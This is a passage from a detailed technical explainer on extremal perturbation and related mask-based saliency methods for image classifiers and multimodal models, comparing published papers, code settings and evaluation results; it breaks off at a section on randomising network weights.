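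8. Multiply the weight by 1.0035 and return to step 3, for 800 steps in all.

The program returns one mask for each requested area, and the user has to choose a* by comparing the scores with the target.

Starting with a mask that keeps everything is less risky here than in the 2017 method, whose search could stop immediately if the score was saturated. The area penalty forces the mask to shrink even where the score has no gradient. In a deletion search, the same starting grid removes everything, so the score starts low.

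Mirroring protects less against artefacts than the random shifts of the 2017 method, which moved the image under a fixed mask. Here the program applies the mask before mirroring, so the mask and the image stay aligned, and most of the protection has to come from the smoothness of the mask.

The program runs a separate search for each area, in parallel. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, contrasts this with XRAI, which also selects a region of a set area but adds one superpixel at a time until it reaches that area. Adding parts one by one can miss the best region of a given size, as deletion in the three-feature example showed.

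### The area that the code counts

TorchRay sorts the values of a mask that is larger than the image. It adds a margin, which Fong and colleagues say avoids border effects, so the mask for a 224-pixel image is 260 by 260 pixels. TorchRay applies only the central part to the image but computes the area over the whole mask, including the margin.

A request for 10% thus allows 6,760 of the 67,600 padded pixels. If they all lie inside the image, they cover 13.5% of its 50,176 pixels. A request for 20% can cover 27%, and a request for 80% allows more pixels than the image has, although some of that total goes to the mask's soft edges, which extend into the margin. The mask is returned without the margin, so its average gives the true area. This difference matters when comparing methods at "the same area".

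### Where the paper and the code differ

The paper and the code describe the same method with different settings:

| Setting | Paper | TorchRay |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% | 10% unless the user asks for others |
| Steps | 1,600 | 800 |
| Area penalty | Sum of squared differences | Average of squared differences |
| Starting weight | 300 | 300 |
| Increase in weight | Doubled after one third and two thirds of the steps | Multiplied by 1.0035 at each step |
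| Final weight | 1,200 | About 4,900 |
| Kernel | exp(max(0, z − 1)²/4) | exp(−2 × max(0, z − 0.5)²) |
| Choice of a* | Smallest area that reaches the intact image's score | Left to the user |

The paper and the code both start with a weight of 300, but the paper applies it to a sum and the code to an average. Over 67,600 values, the code's weight is equivalent to about 0.004 on the sum. Using the paper's formula with the paper's weight would therefore impose a far stiffer constraint than the code does, and risk the premature choice described above. The code's final weight is still strict, since a mask that exceeds its target area by 1% of the padded pixels loses about 49 points, while the logits in the paper's porcupine example reach only about 35.

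The kernel in the paper has a different problem. Here z is the distance from the centre, in units of the kernel's width:

| Distance z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| With a minus sign in the exponent | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Formula in the code | 1 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As printed, the kernel grows with distance. This contradicts the paper's description of a kernel that is flat in the centre and then decays, and it violates the assumption behind both proven properties, that the kernel never exceeds 1. The code has a minus sign that the printed formula lacks, so the paper almost certainly contains a misprint. Fong reprinted the formula unchanged in 2020. Adding the sign still doesn't reproduce the code's kernel, whatever the unit of distance, because the standard deviation of the fall-off equals the radius of the flat part in the code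 but is 1.4 times that radius in the corrected formula.

A caption in the supplement gives the mask's starting value as ½, but in both the paper and the code every parameter starts at 1.

For these reasons, starting from the code is safer than starting from the formulas. Facebook Research archived Fong and Vedaldi's *TorchRay* repository in September 2021, so it no longer receives fixes, and its stated licence excludes commercial use.

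### The settings that remain

Fong and colleagues write that their area constraint and smooth masks let them remove all tunable settings from the optimisation problem. This is true of the trade-off between score, area and roughness in the definition, which was the main weakness of the 2017 method. Many other choices remain, and several of them change the question that the mask answers:

- the score, and whether to preserve, delete or do both
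- the areas to try and the target score
- the type of fill and its maximum strength
- the width and shape of the kernel

The kernel replaces the old smoothness weight. In the earlier strip of nine cells, with evidence only in cells 4 and 6, fixing the area at two cells gives the right answer if the kernel is narrow enough to leave a gap at cell 5. With a wider kernel, no mask in M can separate cells 4 and 6. The kernel width is easier to interpret because it is measured in pixels, whereas a smoothness weight of 0.01 has no plain meaning.

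The number of steps, the learning rate, the temperature and the grid spacing are meant to affect only how well the search works. The area weight is meant to do the same, but it also affects the shape of the mask. A smooth mask can never exactly match a list of zeros and ones, because its edges pass through the values in between, so some penalty always remains, and it grows with the length of the boundary. Fong and colleagues mention this in the supplement as a benefit, since it encourages compact masks.

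With the code's kernel, a round mask with an area of 10% has an average penalty of roughly 0.007. Two separate discs with the same total area have 41% more boundary and an average penalty of about 0.010. The difference equals about one point of score at the starting weight and about 14 at the final weight. The penalty therefore favours a single region, and the best mask by this measure could be one disc even if two separate regions gave a clearly higher score. Gradient descent moves boundaries only a little at a time, though, so regions that separate early may survive, and the supplement shows masks that pick out several objects.

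The number of steps also affects the final weight, because the code raises the weight at every step. Running it for 1,600 steps, to match the paper, increases the final weight from 4,900 to about 80,000. To run that many steps without increasing the final weight, a user would also have to reduce the growth factor to 1.00175. This requires editing the code, because the function has no option for it.

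## Choosing the area and reading the mask

Plotting mask score against mask area for an extremal perturbation search shows how much of the image must be visible for the network to produce a high score.

### Sweeping the area

Fong and colleagues search at 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. Reading the results takes four kinds of score:

1. the score of the intact image
2. the score of the fully blurred image
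3. for each area, the score when only the mask's region stays sharp
4. for each area, the score when only that region is blurred

The last two form curves, and the first two are horizontal lines for comparison. Normally the preservation curve rises from the blurred score towards the intact one, and the deletion curve falls from the intact score towards the blurred one.

In the 2019 paper's example, a photograph of a porcupine, the preservation curve shows the region alone scoring higher than the whole photograph once its area passes about 15%. On the deletion curve, blurring a region of about 20% lowers the score roughly as far as blurring everything. The masks were optimized only to preserve the score, so the deletion curve is an independent check. Together, the curves are good evidence that about a fifth of this image is both sufficient and necessary when blur replaces the hidden pixels.

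The amount by which the masked score exceeds the intact score is less informative. The rest of the photograph may contain something that counts against "porcupine", but the search also favours any mask that raises the score, whatever the reason.

In a sweep, a larger mask doesn't have to contain the smaller ones. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) points out that the method computes each mask from scratch, so it can select different regions at different areas. Fong and Vedaldi's successor paper nevertheless describes a sweep as revealing the image in order of decreasing importance, starting with an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard at 5% area. That description is justified only if each mask contains the smaller ones. In the three-feature example, the best single feature to delete was not part of the best pair.

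Very small areas need a narrower kernel. With the default settings of Facebook Research's code, a single full-strength blob covers 2.4% of the padded mask, so requesting 1% can only produce a faint mask.

### How the target changes the mask

With the intact image's score as the target, Fong and colleagues report these chosen areas in their supplement for 58 labelled ImageNet photographs:

| Chosen area | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
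|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3 | 17 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The target can also be a fraction of the intact score, but a fraction of a logit has no fixed meaning. Suppose the intact image has a logit of 20 and the blurred one a logit of 5. A target of 80% is then 16. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the target becomes 24, which corresponds to 14 on the old scale. Measuring from the blurred score avoids this:

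normalised score = (score with the mask − blurred score) / (intact score − blurred score)

A normalised target of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of 17 on the old scale in both cases. The supplement uses this formula for its bar charts and caps the bars at 1.25. (The printed formula takes the maximum of the ratio and 1.25 where it should take the minimum.)

The region can be much smaller if it only has to preserve the predicted class, rather than the original confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ranked pixels by their influence and added them to a blank image in that order. On average, the network predicted the original class with about 4% of the image. Matching the original confidence took about 53%, but this condition also required that removing the region change the class and that the confidence match to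 four decimal places.

One of their photographs shows a washbasin, which ResNet-50 recognised with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny region kept "washbasin" as the top class, but with only 0.04 confidence. A larger region reached 0.757. Adding pixels until the confidence fell back to exactly 0.6 required 82% of the image. A rule that accepts any score at or above the original would have stopped at the 0.757 region.

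The right target therefore depends on the question. Finding what is enough for the network to name the class requires a lower target than finding what accounts for its full confidence. A published mask should come with its target, and preferably with the whole curve.

### Comparing areas between networks and images

A small area may reflect the network rather than concentrated evidence in the image. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched each of 1,000 ImageNet images for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the top class in each of 15 networks. The average size ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, to 25% for an Inception-ResNet. For a photograph of a seashell, ResNet-152 needed only a few pixels, in a completely different place from those of the other networks shown. The sets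 are only approximately minimal, so some of these differences may come from the search.

Evidence conflicts on whether an unusual area indicates a misclassified image. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified images in all 15 networks, while Carter and colleagues found larger sets for correctly classified images on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different images and different targets, with one requiring the same top class and the other a fixed level of confidence. Area is a poor indicator of misclassification unless it is calibrated for the particular network and target.

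### The pointing game

The 2019 paper's main numerical comparison is the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest point falls on an object of the right class. A point within 15 pixels of the object also counts, according to Facebook's *Benchmarking* page.

An extremal mask is nearly binary and has no single highest point. Fong and colleagues therefore added up masks for four areas and blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side. The areas were 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% for PASCAL VOC, and 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10% for COCO, whose objects are smaller. A pixel scores highest if it lies in all four masks and so do its neighbours. These are the percentages of hits:

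| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 | **90.7** | 49.7 | **58.5** |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | **54.2** | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbation | **88.0** | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

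Extremal perturbation leads only for VGG16 on VOC, by 1.1 points over RISE and 1.4 over Grad-CAM. These leads are smaller than the difference between implementations of RISE, which scored 88.9% for ResNet-50 on VOC in its own paper but 86.4% here. On COCO, extremal perturbation trails Grad-CAM, which needs far less computation, with both networks.

The results are still much better than the 37.5% that the 2017 method reached on COCO with GoogLeNet. Part of the improvement may come from the change of network or from how the point is extracted. For example, adding up several masks and blurring them avoids most ties for the highest value.

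The game shows that small, high-scoring regions usually overlap on the object. It does not test the method's central idea, however, because it uses no target score and no chosen area, and the user has to adapt the list of areas to the size of the objects.

### Does a larger region always score higher?

Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence would lower the network's confidence, so the best mask of a larger area would score at least as high as the best mask of a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. They concluded that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily.

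The test compares only areas below the chosen one. If the chosen area is 5%, the reported grid has no smaller area, and if it is 10%, only the 5% mask is left, so there is nothing to compare. These images pass automatically, and they make up 20 of the 58 photographs in the table of chosen areas. Another 27 have a chosen area of 20%, which leaves a single comparison, between 5% and 10%.

This alone makes little difference to the result. If the same proportions hold for the whole validation set, about 66% of the images could have failed. The 1.55% that did are about 2.4% of those.

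Excluding the larger areas matters more, because it leaves out the range where the score falls again. In the porcupine example, the preserved region scores higher than the whole photograph, so the score must fall somewhere between that region and the full image. The same is true of every image whose chosen mask scores higher than the intact image.

Even below the chosen area, a rising curve shows only that *some* larger region scores at least as high, because the search picks the most favourable pixels each time. Adding particular pixels can still lower the score. Kelly and Chockler found a small region that ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug", as it did the whole photograph. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another), the label changed to a young newt. The 98.45% is therefore good evidence that the best score rises with area up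 to the target, but not that adding pixels never lowers a network's score.

### Could a smaller mask have been enough?

The 2019 paper's claim that no smaller mask reaches the target applies only to smooth masks. In practice, it also depends on the grid of areas and on whether the search succeeds.

Masks that aren't smooth can be much smaller. Carter and colleagues let their search keep any set of pixels, however scattered, and replaced the rest with the average colour. Inception v3 stayed at least 90% confident with an average of 9.1% of the pixels. Many of these pixels lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table around a pizza, on bamboo beside a panda, or in the sky around a traffic light. The area chosen for smooth masks was at least 10% of the image in 55 of the 58 photographs listed earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the network, fill and target were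 all different, but they make it very unlikely that the claim holds for masks of every shape.

Requiring a smooth mask is reasonable when the goal is to find a recognisable part of an object, but it prevents an extremal mask from revealing that a network relies on scattered pixels. For example, the mask could select a patch of the panda's face even if the network would be just as confident when shown only scattered pixels of bamboo.

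Because the search tests only a grid of areas, "between 10 and 20%" is more accurate than "20%" when reporting a chosen area of 20%. Searching again at 12, 14, 16 and 18% narrows the range, and each area takes the usual amount of computation.

Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best smooth mask. Kelly and Chockler prove that even checking whether a set of pixels is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, which makes a fast exact method unlikely, but their proof concerns arbitrary sets of pixels rather than smooth masks. Some failures can be found by widening the edges of the 10% mask until it covers 20% and comparing its score with that of the 20% mask from the search. If the enlarged mask scores better, the search missed a better answer. Running the search from different random starting grids is another check, though it requires changing the code.

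### Several regions may each be enough

Even a perfect search returns only one region for each area, and another region of the same size may be equally good. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for such alternatives in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for combinations of patches that gave VGG at least 90% of its original confidence, but less than that if any one patch was removed. Their beam search added one patch at a time and kept up to 15 of the best combinations at each step.

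Ten patches or fewer, at most about 20% of the area, were enough for 80% of the images. In one goldfinch photograph, three different regions each gave a confident prediction.

It is less clear how common this is. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two regions per image that share no patches, or about five if two regions may share one patch. But in another table in the same paper, 79% of the images have only one region when no overlap is allowed, and 15% have two. These percentages imply an average of about 1.2, so the two tables cannot both be right.

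*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives a second estimate, for ResNet-50. Its program moves a circular window over the image, without being tied to a grid, until the visible part suffices, then removes unneeded pixels. With a target of 90% of the original confidence, it found at least two non-overlapping regions in 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet images, or 48%. The grid search of Shitole and colleagues found them in 30% of the same images. The target affects the number of regions as well as their size. When a region only had to keep the original top class, the new program found at least two such regions in 92% of the images.

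Looking for alternative regions can expose a fault that a single mask would miss. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and Chockler and colleagues found three small regions that were each enough for that label. Two contained part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25.

The deletion curve helps detect such cases. If blurring the extremal region leaves the score high, the rest of the image is also enough for a high score, and a second search there can find another region. For the porcupine, blurring the region lowered the score to that of the fully blurred image, so the remainder as a whole was not enough. A smaller part of the remainder could still be enough if the other pixels in the remainder lower the score, as in the ladybug example.

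Showing every region can overwhelm the reader. Shitole and colleagues instead draw a graph with up to three dissimilar regions at the top and, below each, the confidence after removing further patches. They asked 60 students which of two partly covered images would score higher. With the graph, participants got 8.6 of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM, 5.4 for a mask-optimisation method and 5 expected from guessing. Participants who saw the regions without the scores below them did significantly worse than those with the full graph, so seeing several regions was only part of the benefit.

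Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, combine such regions across a whole class. They found three minimal sufficient regions in one photograph of a bee-eater. They describe each region by the parts it covers, such as head, wing and beak, and then look for a short list of part combinations that accounts for as many of the class's images as possible.

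### Masks over internal channels

The area constraint works on any list of mask values, so Fong and colleagues also apply it inside the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called channels, each showing how strongly one learned pattern responds at each position. A channel mask has one value per channel and multiplies the whole grid by it. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l and g is the rest of the network, the search maximises

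g(m⊗f_l(x)) − λ × R_a(m)

Here the "area" a is the number of channels to keep. Channels don't have neighbours the way pixels do, so the search doesn't use smooth masks, and it removes a channel by setting it to zero instead of blurring it.

The experiments use GoogLeNet's inception4d layer, which has 528 channels of 14 by 14 values. The search runs for 300 steps at each of 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and again selects the smallest size that reaches the intact image's score. In the paper's main example, 25 channels are enough.

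A list of 25 channel numbers means nothing to a person, so the paper uses two kinds of picture. Adding up the grids of the selected channels gives a heatmap of where they respond. The other picture comes from feature inversion, which searches for an image I that makes the layer respond in a chosen way:

I* = the image I that maximises (m⊗f_l(x)) · f_l(I)

The dot product is large when the image I strongly activates the selected channels in the same places as the original photograph does. Comparing the picture made from the selected channels with one made from all 528 channels shows which visual features the selected channels carry.

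Fong and colleagues then average the masks of all the validation images in a class and take the channel with the highest average as the most important for that class. They show example photographs for two such channels, along with feature inversions that resemble the class.

This evidence is mostly visual. The paper does not measure how specific the channels are or compare them with channels chosen in a simpler way, such as by average activation. Setting hundreds of channels to zero also produces activations that the later layers never received in training. Filling an image with grey causes the same problem. The target is a logit for one class, so a mask can reach it even if another class scores higher.

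In 17 of the supplement's 40 labelled examples, Fong and colleagues find that a single channel out of 528 reaches the target. This striking result may not reflect how GoogLeNet recognises objects, because the printed class names don't match the pictures. The captions mention snakes, a crib, porcupines and a baseball player, while the labels include "chain mail", "skunk" and "fireboat". The mix-up may affect only the printed names. But if the search also used the wrong classes, it was preserving scores for things that were not in the photographs. Those scores would usually be low to begin with, so one channel could easily reach them.

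A numerical test would be more convincing. One could switch off the channel selected for a class while the network classifies new photographs of that class, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off other, equally active channels.

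## Changing the mask's shape, filling or search

Finding an extremal perturbation takes hundreds of gradient steps per image. The method restricts the mask to smooth shapes of a set area, blurs whatever the mask hides and usually preserves the score of one class. Other methods change one or more of these choices, and several depend on the kind of weighted penalty that fixing the area was meant to avoid.

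### Predicting the mask with a second network

Dabkowski and Gal train a second network to produce the masks. Given an image and a class, it returns a mask in a single forward pass. It processes more than 100 images per second on a standard graphics processor, which is fast enough for video. After training, it runs without the classifier.

During training, the masking network minimises

λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × area − log f(m⊗x) + λ₃ × f((1−m)⊗x)^λ₄

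where f is the probability of the class. The last two terms reward preservation and deletion together, as the hybrid search does. The exponent λ₄ is 0.3, which keeps up the pressure on small probabilities. Lowering the probability after deletion from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the powered value by about 0.06, nearly six times as much as without the exponent. (The printed area weight of 0.001 is hard to reconcile with the formula. The area is an average between 0 and 1, so keeping the whole image would add only 0.001 to the total.)

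When Dabkowski and Gal always gave the network the correct class during training, it ignored the class and masked the most prominent object. They therefore supply a wrong class 30% of the time and apply only the area penalty in those cases, which trains the network to return an empty mask. They also choose the fill at random, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the masks can't depend on one particular fill.

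Each classifier needs its own masking network, which Dabkowski and Gal trained on 250,000 ImageNet images. The masks then reflect what usually works for similar images. They consider this an advantage, because a mask optimised for a single image can overfit to it, but it's a drawback when investigating one strange mistake. If a classifier relies on a ruler in only a few skin photographs, a masking network may learn to highlight the mole in every photograph, including those few.

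The masking network can also add its own biases, as Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge. Their masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. This may be because the two classifiers use similar evidence, or because both masking networks contained the same pretrained ResNet-50 with fixed weights. When Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking network from scratch on CIFAR-10, its masks still showed recognisable objects. Pretraining is therefore unnecessary for such images, but a recognisable object doesn't prove that the classifier relied on it. Running a direct search on a sample of images would show how often the predicted mask misses a better region.

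### Integrated gradients as the search direction

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, keep the weighted deletion objective from 2017 and change the direction of each step. A search that follows the ordinary gradient can stop at a poor mask because it sees only the slope at the current one. But we already know a mask that makes the score low, namely the one that removes everything. Their method, I-GOS, averages the gradients along the straight line between that empty mask and the current mask m:

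direction for the score = (1/S) × [sum over s = 1, …, S of the gradient of f at the mask (s/S)m]

S is usually 20. I-GOS adds the ordinary gradients of the area and smoothness penalties and moves the mask against the total.

In the three-feature example, with a penalty of 0.3 per removed feature, the 2017 search gets stuck when it starts with everything kept. The averaged derivatives at that starting point are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The first two exceed the penalty, so a search that uses these averages removes the redundant pair and reaches the best mask. This calculation uses a plain average, as Integrated Gradients does. Read literally, the paper's formula also multiplies each gradient by s/S, which would reduce 0.5 to about 0.13 and leave the search stuck.

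The averaged direction isn't the gradient of the objective, so following it may not improve the mask. I-GOS therefore tries a large step first, measures the objective, and shortens the step until the improvement is big enough. If the step reaches a set minimum length, I-GOS takes it anyway. Qi and colleagues can't prove that the procedure converges. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

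I-GOS usually needs 10 to 20 steps, and Qi and colleagues report that it runs faster than the 2017 method. Each step uses 20 gradients, so the total is 200 to 400, about as many as the 300 in the 2017 method, but a graphics processor can compute the 20 gradients in each step together. Khorram, Lawson and Li extended I-GOS in 2021 as iGOS++, which optimises for both removing and preserving evidence.

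### One smooth outline

*Extremal Contours* replaces the grid of mask parameters with a single closed outline. The outline has a centre c and a radius that varies with the angle θ:

r(θ) = r₀ + s × tanh(real part of [w₁e^(iθ) + w₂e^(2iθ) + … + w_K e^(Kiθ)])

The term with k = 2 stretches the circle into an oval, and higher terms add finer bumps. The factor s keeps the radius between 0.1 and 1, where image coordinates run from −1 to 1. The centre takes two parameters, r₀ takes one, and each of the K complex coefficients w_k takes two, for a total of 2K + 3. The default K = 5 gives 13 parameters, compared with 1,024 in the TorchRay grid.

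A pixel at distance ρ from the centre gets the mask value

m = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [ρ − r(θ)]))

which is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would hide the inside.) The sharpness τ rises from 1 to 100 during the search. The soft edge at the start covers most of the image, so the outline can still receive gradients from an object some distance away.

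The result is always one connected region without holes, and with only 13 parameters the optimisation has little freedom to build an artefact. The smallest possible circle covers about 0.8% of the image, whereas a single full-strength blob in TorchRay covers 3.3%. The paper suggests that doctors could also adjust such an outline by hand on medical scans.

The shape restriction also rules out rings and deep hollows, because a straight line from the centre to any point of the region has to stay inside the region. Long, thin objects are hard to outline too. For a bar ten times as long as it is wide, the radius has to fall to half its maximum within about 12 degrees, but the finest wave with K = 5 spans 72 degrees. If the evidence is in two separate places, such as a car's two headlights, a single outline can cover both only by including the bonnet.

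*Extremal Contours* also tries two or four outlines at once and keeps every pixel that lies inside at least one. The user has to choose how many outlines to use, and outlines that start in exactly the same place receive the same gradients and never separate. Even several outlines fit elongated objects poorly, and the paper shows one image in which four fail to cover the main objects.

The method changes the target as well as the shape. It searches for a region whose embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes to represent a whole image, stays similar to the original image's when the region is shown alone and becomes dissimilar when the region is removed. This objective doesn't refer to any class, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the outline can't show which part supports "dog" unless the user replaces the objective with a class score.

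The area is again a weighted penalty. If c is the cosine similarity between the original embedding and the embedding of the preserved region, the weight is 1/(1 − c), up to a maximum of 5. The weight is 2 at a similarity of 0.5 and reaches 5 at 0.8, so the penalty on area is strongest once the region preserves the embedding well. A second version sets a target area but still enforces it with a weighted penalty.

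### SEAMS: a learned budget and a mixed fill

SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced, gives every pixel its own parameter. It turns these parameters into a mask in three steps:

1. Make each parameter positive with a smooth version of ReLU called softplus, which gives u.
2. Divide u by its average over the image and multiply by a budget α between 0 and 1.
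3. Cut off any value above 1.

Suppose there are ten pixels and α is 0.2. One pixel has u = 12, another has 6 and the rest have 0.25 each, so the average is 2. The second step gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.025, and the third reduces the 1.2 to 1. Raising u for one pixel lowers the scaled values of all the others. Anything above 1 is lost, so the search does better to shift the excess to other pixels. The final average is 0.18, so α is an upper limit on the mask's area, not an exact setting. Trędowicz and colleagues report that finished masks are nearly binary, although the method does no sorting.

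The search optimises the budget α along with the mask. It minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs for the masked and original images, plus 2α. This is convenient, but it brings back the old trade-off. If the output is a class probability p, an empty mask that lowers it to 0 gives a loss of only p². A mask that preserves p perfectly does better only if its budget is below p²/2, which is about 40% of the image for p = 0.9 but only 0.5% for p = 0.1. A small mask can therefore again reflect low confidence.

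Where the mask is 0, SEAMS takes a share α of the fill from a heavily distorted copy of the photograph and the rest from a blurred copy. The distortions include rotation, swirling, colour changes and grey rectangles, and change at every step. They make it harder for the mask to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring, although with a budget of 2% the fill is 98% blur. SEAMS also slightly rotates, crops and recolours each masked image before it enters the network. The mask has no smoothness constraint, so most of the protection against artefacts has to come from these random changes.

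Changing the fill shows how much the result depends on it. On ten images, the class probability averaged 0.93 with blur around the mask and 0.68 with grey. For a spaniel, it fell from 0.93 to 0.34. Trędowicz and colleagues call the grey results conservative because the search never used grey. The drop also means that the masked pixels are often sufficient only with the blurred surroundings.

SEAMS can also preserve outputs other than a class probability, such as the embedding or the full set of patch tokens, which describe the image patch by patch. For a photograph of a sundae, a vision transformer assigned a probability of 0.47 to "ice cream" and 0.44 to "chocolate sauce". The mask for ice cream lay on the white scoop and the mask for chocolate sauce on the brown drizzle, each with a budget of about 1.5%. The mask that preserved the embedding needed a budget of 10.5% and covered both the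 scoop and the drizzle.

### Different masks for different networks

Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks from a small vision transformer (ViT-S/16) and a small convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny). Overlap here is the number of pixels that both masks keep, divided by the number that either keeps. The budgets are averages over ten images.

| Preserved output | Budget, ViT | Budget, ConvNeXt | Overlap between runs, ViT | Overlap between runs, ConvNeXt | Overlap between the networks |
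|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Embedding | 8.6% | 2.8% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Patch tokens | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

For two masks of equal size, an overlap of 0.6 means they share 75% of their pixels, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share 23%. The gap is too large to come from the random distortions. However, every run starts from the same flat mask, so comparing runs doesn't show whether a different starting mask would lead to another region.

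Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks can rely on substantially different evidence, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. They kept 10% of the pixels, filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels and tested each mask on both networks. The transformer's masks gave an average class probability of 58.8% on the transformer and 53.6% on ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's masks gave 67.7% on ConvNeXt and 60.3% on the transformer. Scattered random pixels also did fairly well, at 43.9% on ConvNeXt and 51.6% on the transformer, because this fill can partly reconstruct an image from evenly spread pixels.

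Each network could thus often recognise the class from the other's mask. In a basket of strawberries, either network may need only one strawberry, and the two searches may select different ones. The low overlap is good evidence that a mask found for one network poorly predicts where the search will end for another, but weaker evidence that either network does not use the pixels the other's mask selected.

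### TRACE: searching without gradients

TRACE searches for a set of exactly k regions using only the model's outputs. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the image into about 64 superpixels and give each a preference value, starting at 0. One round works as follows:

1. Draw 32 masks. For each mask, add a new random number to every region's preference and keep the k regions with the highest totals.
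2. Run the model on each masked image and record the score.
3. Select the seven masks with the highest scores.
4. For each region, calculate the share of these seven masks that contain it, and move this share 5% of the way towards k/64, the share expected by chance.
5. Convert the share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and move the region's preference 70% of the way to that value.

After five rounds, TRACE returns the highest-scoring mask it has tried. The mask has the right number of regions by construction, so there is no area penalty to tune.

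The preferences change quickly. With k = 10, a region that appears in five of the seven best masks has a preference of about 0.55 after the first round, while one that appears in none has about −3.4. The first is then roughly 50 times as likely as the second to be picked first in a new mask. But a region that has no effect on the score has about a 30% probability of missing all seven masks by chance. A slightly useful region can also miss them by chance, so TRACE may discard it early.

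There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 regions from 64, and TRACE tries at most 160. Gu and colleagues estimate the chance of finding a mask that scores at least 80% as high as the best one. If 0.5% of all masks are that good, 160 random tries succeed 55% of the time. If each round also multiplies the odds of drawing a good mask by 1.5, the chance rises to 88%. The 0.5% and the 1.5 are both assumptions, so these figures only illustrate how the search could work.

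Changing k, the number of regions in the mask, can change the whole selection. Gu and colleagues compared the four highest-ranked regions from six-region masks with four-region masks for the same images. On average, only 43% of the regions matched. TRACE also can't divide a superpixel, so it is better suited to finding which parts of an image matter than to finding their exact boundaries.

### Explaining and correcting answers about images

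A multimodal language model answers a question about an image one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score can be the probability of a token in the answer. Computing gradients through such a model takes a lot of memory. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured 48 GB for iGOS++ when it explained image captions written by LLaVA-1.5 7B. Their method, EAGLE, uses no gradients and needed 16 GB, but it took 258 seconds per image, compared with 36 for iGOS++.

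EAGLE adds one superpixel at a time, choosing the one that most improves a combined preservation and deletion score. Ordering 64 regions this way takes 2,080 trials, each with two versions of the image. Chen and colleagues also use the ordering to estimate how much a token depends on the image, by tracking its probability as the regions appear and adding up how far it rises above its lowest value. A token the model could predict from the sentence alone has a nearly constant probability, so its total is low. Comparing only the full image with no image could miss a dependence, because the probability may rise and then fall as regions are added.

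Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on wrong answers to questions from the RePOPE benchmark about which objects an image contains. For each wrong answer, they applied one TRACE mask and asked the question again. This corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B (94.44%) and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B (96.00%). TRACE used about 165 model calls per image, compared with more than 4,000 for a full ordering like EAGLE's. The full ordering corrected about 99% of answers when every stage counted as an attempt.

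Chen and colleagues describe correcting an answer by removing the regions that caused it. But Gu and colleagues call their version of the test "keep-prefix" and ask whether the selected evidence recovers the correct answer, so their mask seems to hide everything except the ten selected regions, which cover about 16% of the image.

Hiding most of an image can correct an answer for a trivial reason. If the model wrongly says that a photograph contains a fork, it may well answer "no" once 84% of the photograph is hidden, whichever regions remain. Gu and colleagues report no comparison with random masks in this test. The fairest comparison would be with the best of 160 random masks of ten regions, since TRACE also chooses among that many.

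The results show that, for nearly all of these errors, the model answers correctly when given only some small part of the image. They don't show that the hidden regions caused the error, because the search doesn't look for the smallest change that corrects it. TRACE also appears to need the correct answer in advance, since it looks for masks that make that answer likely. If so, it can help a developer study known mistakes but can't correct an answer that nobody has checked.

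## Testing a map against the model and with people

A map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network it is meant to explain. The fastest check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Removing pixels in the map's order of importance takes more computation and shows whether that ranking matches the network's behaviour. Experiments with people are the slowest and are only worth running on a map that has passed the other tests.

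### Randomising the weights

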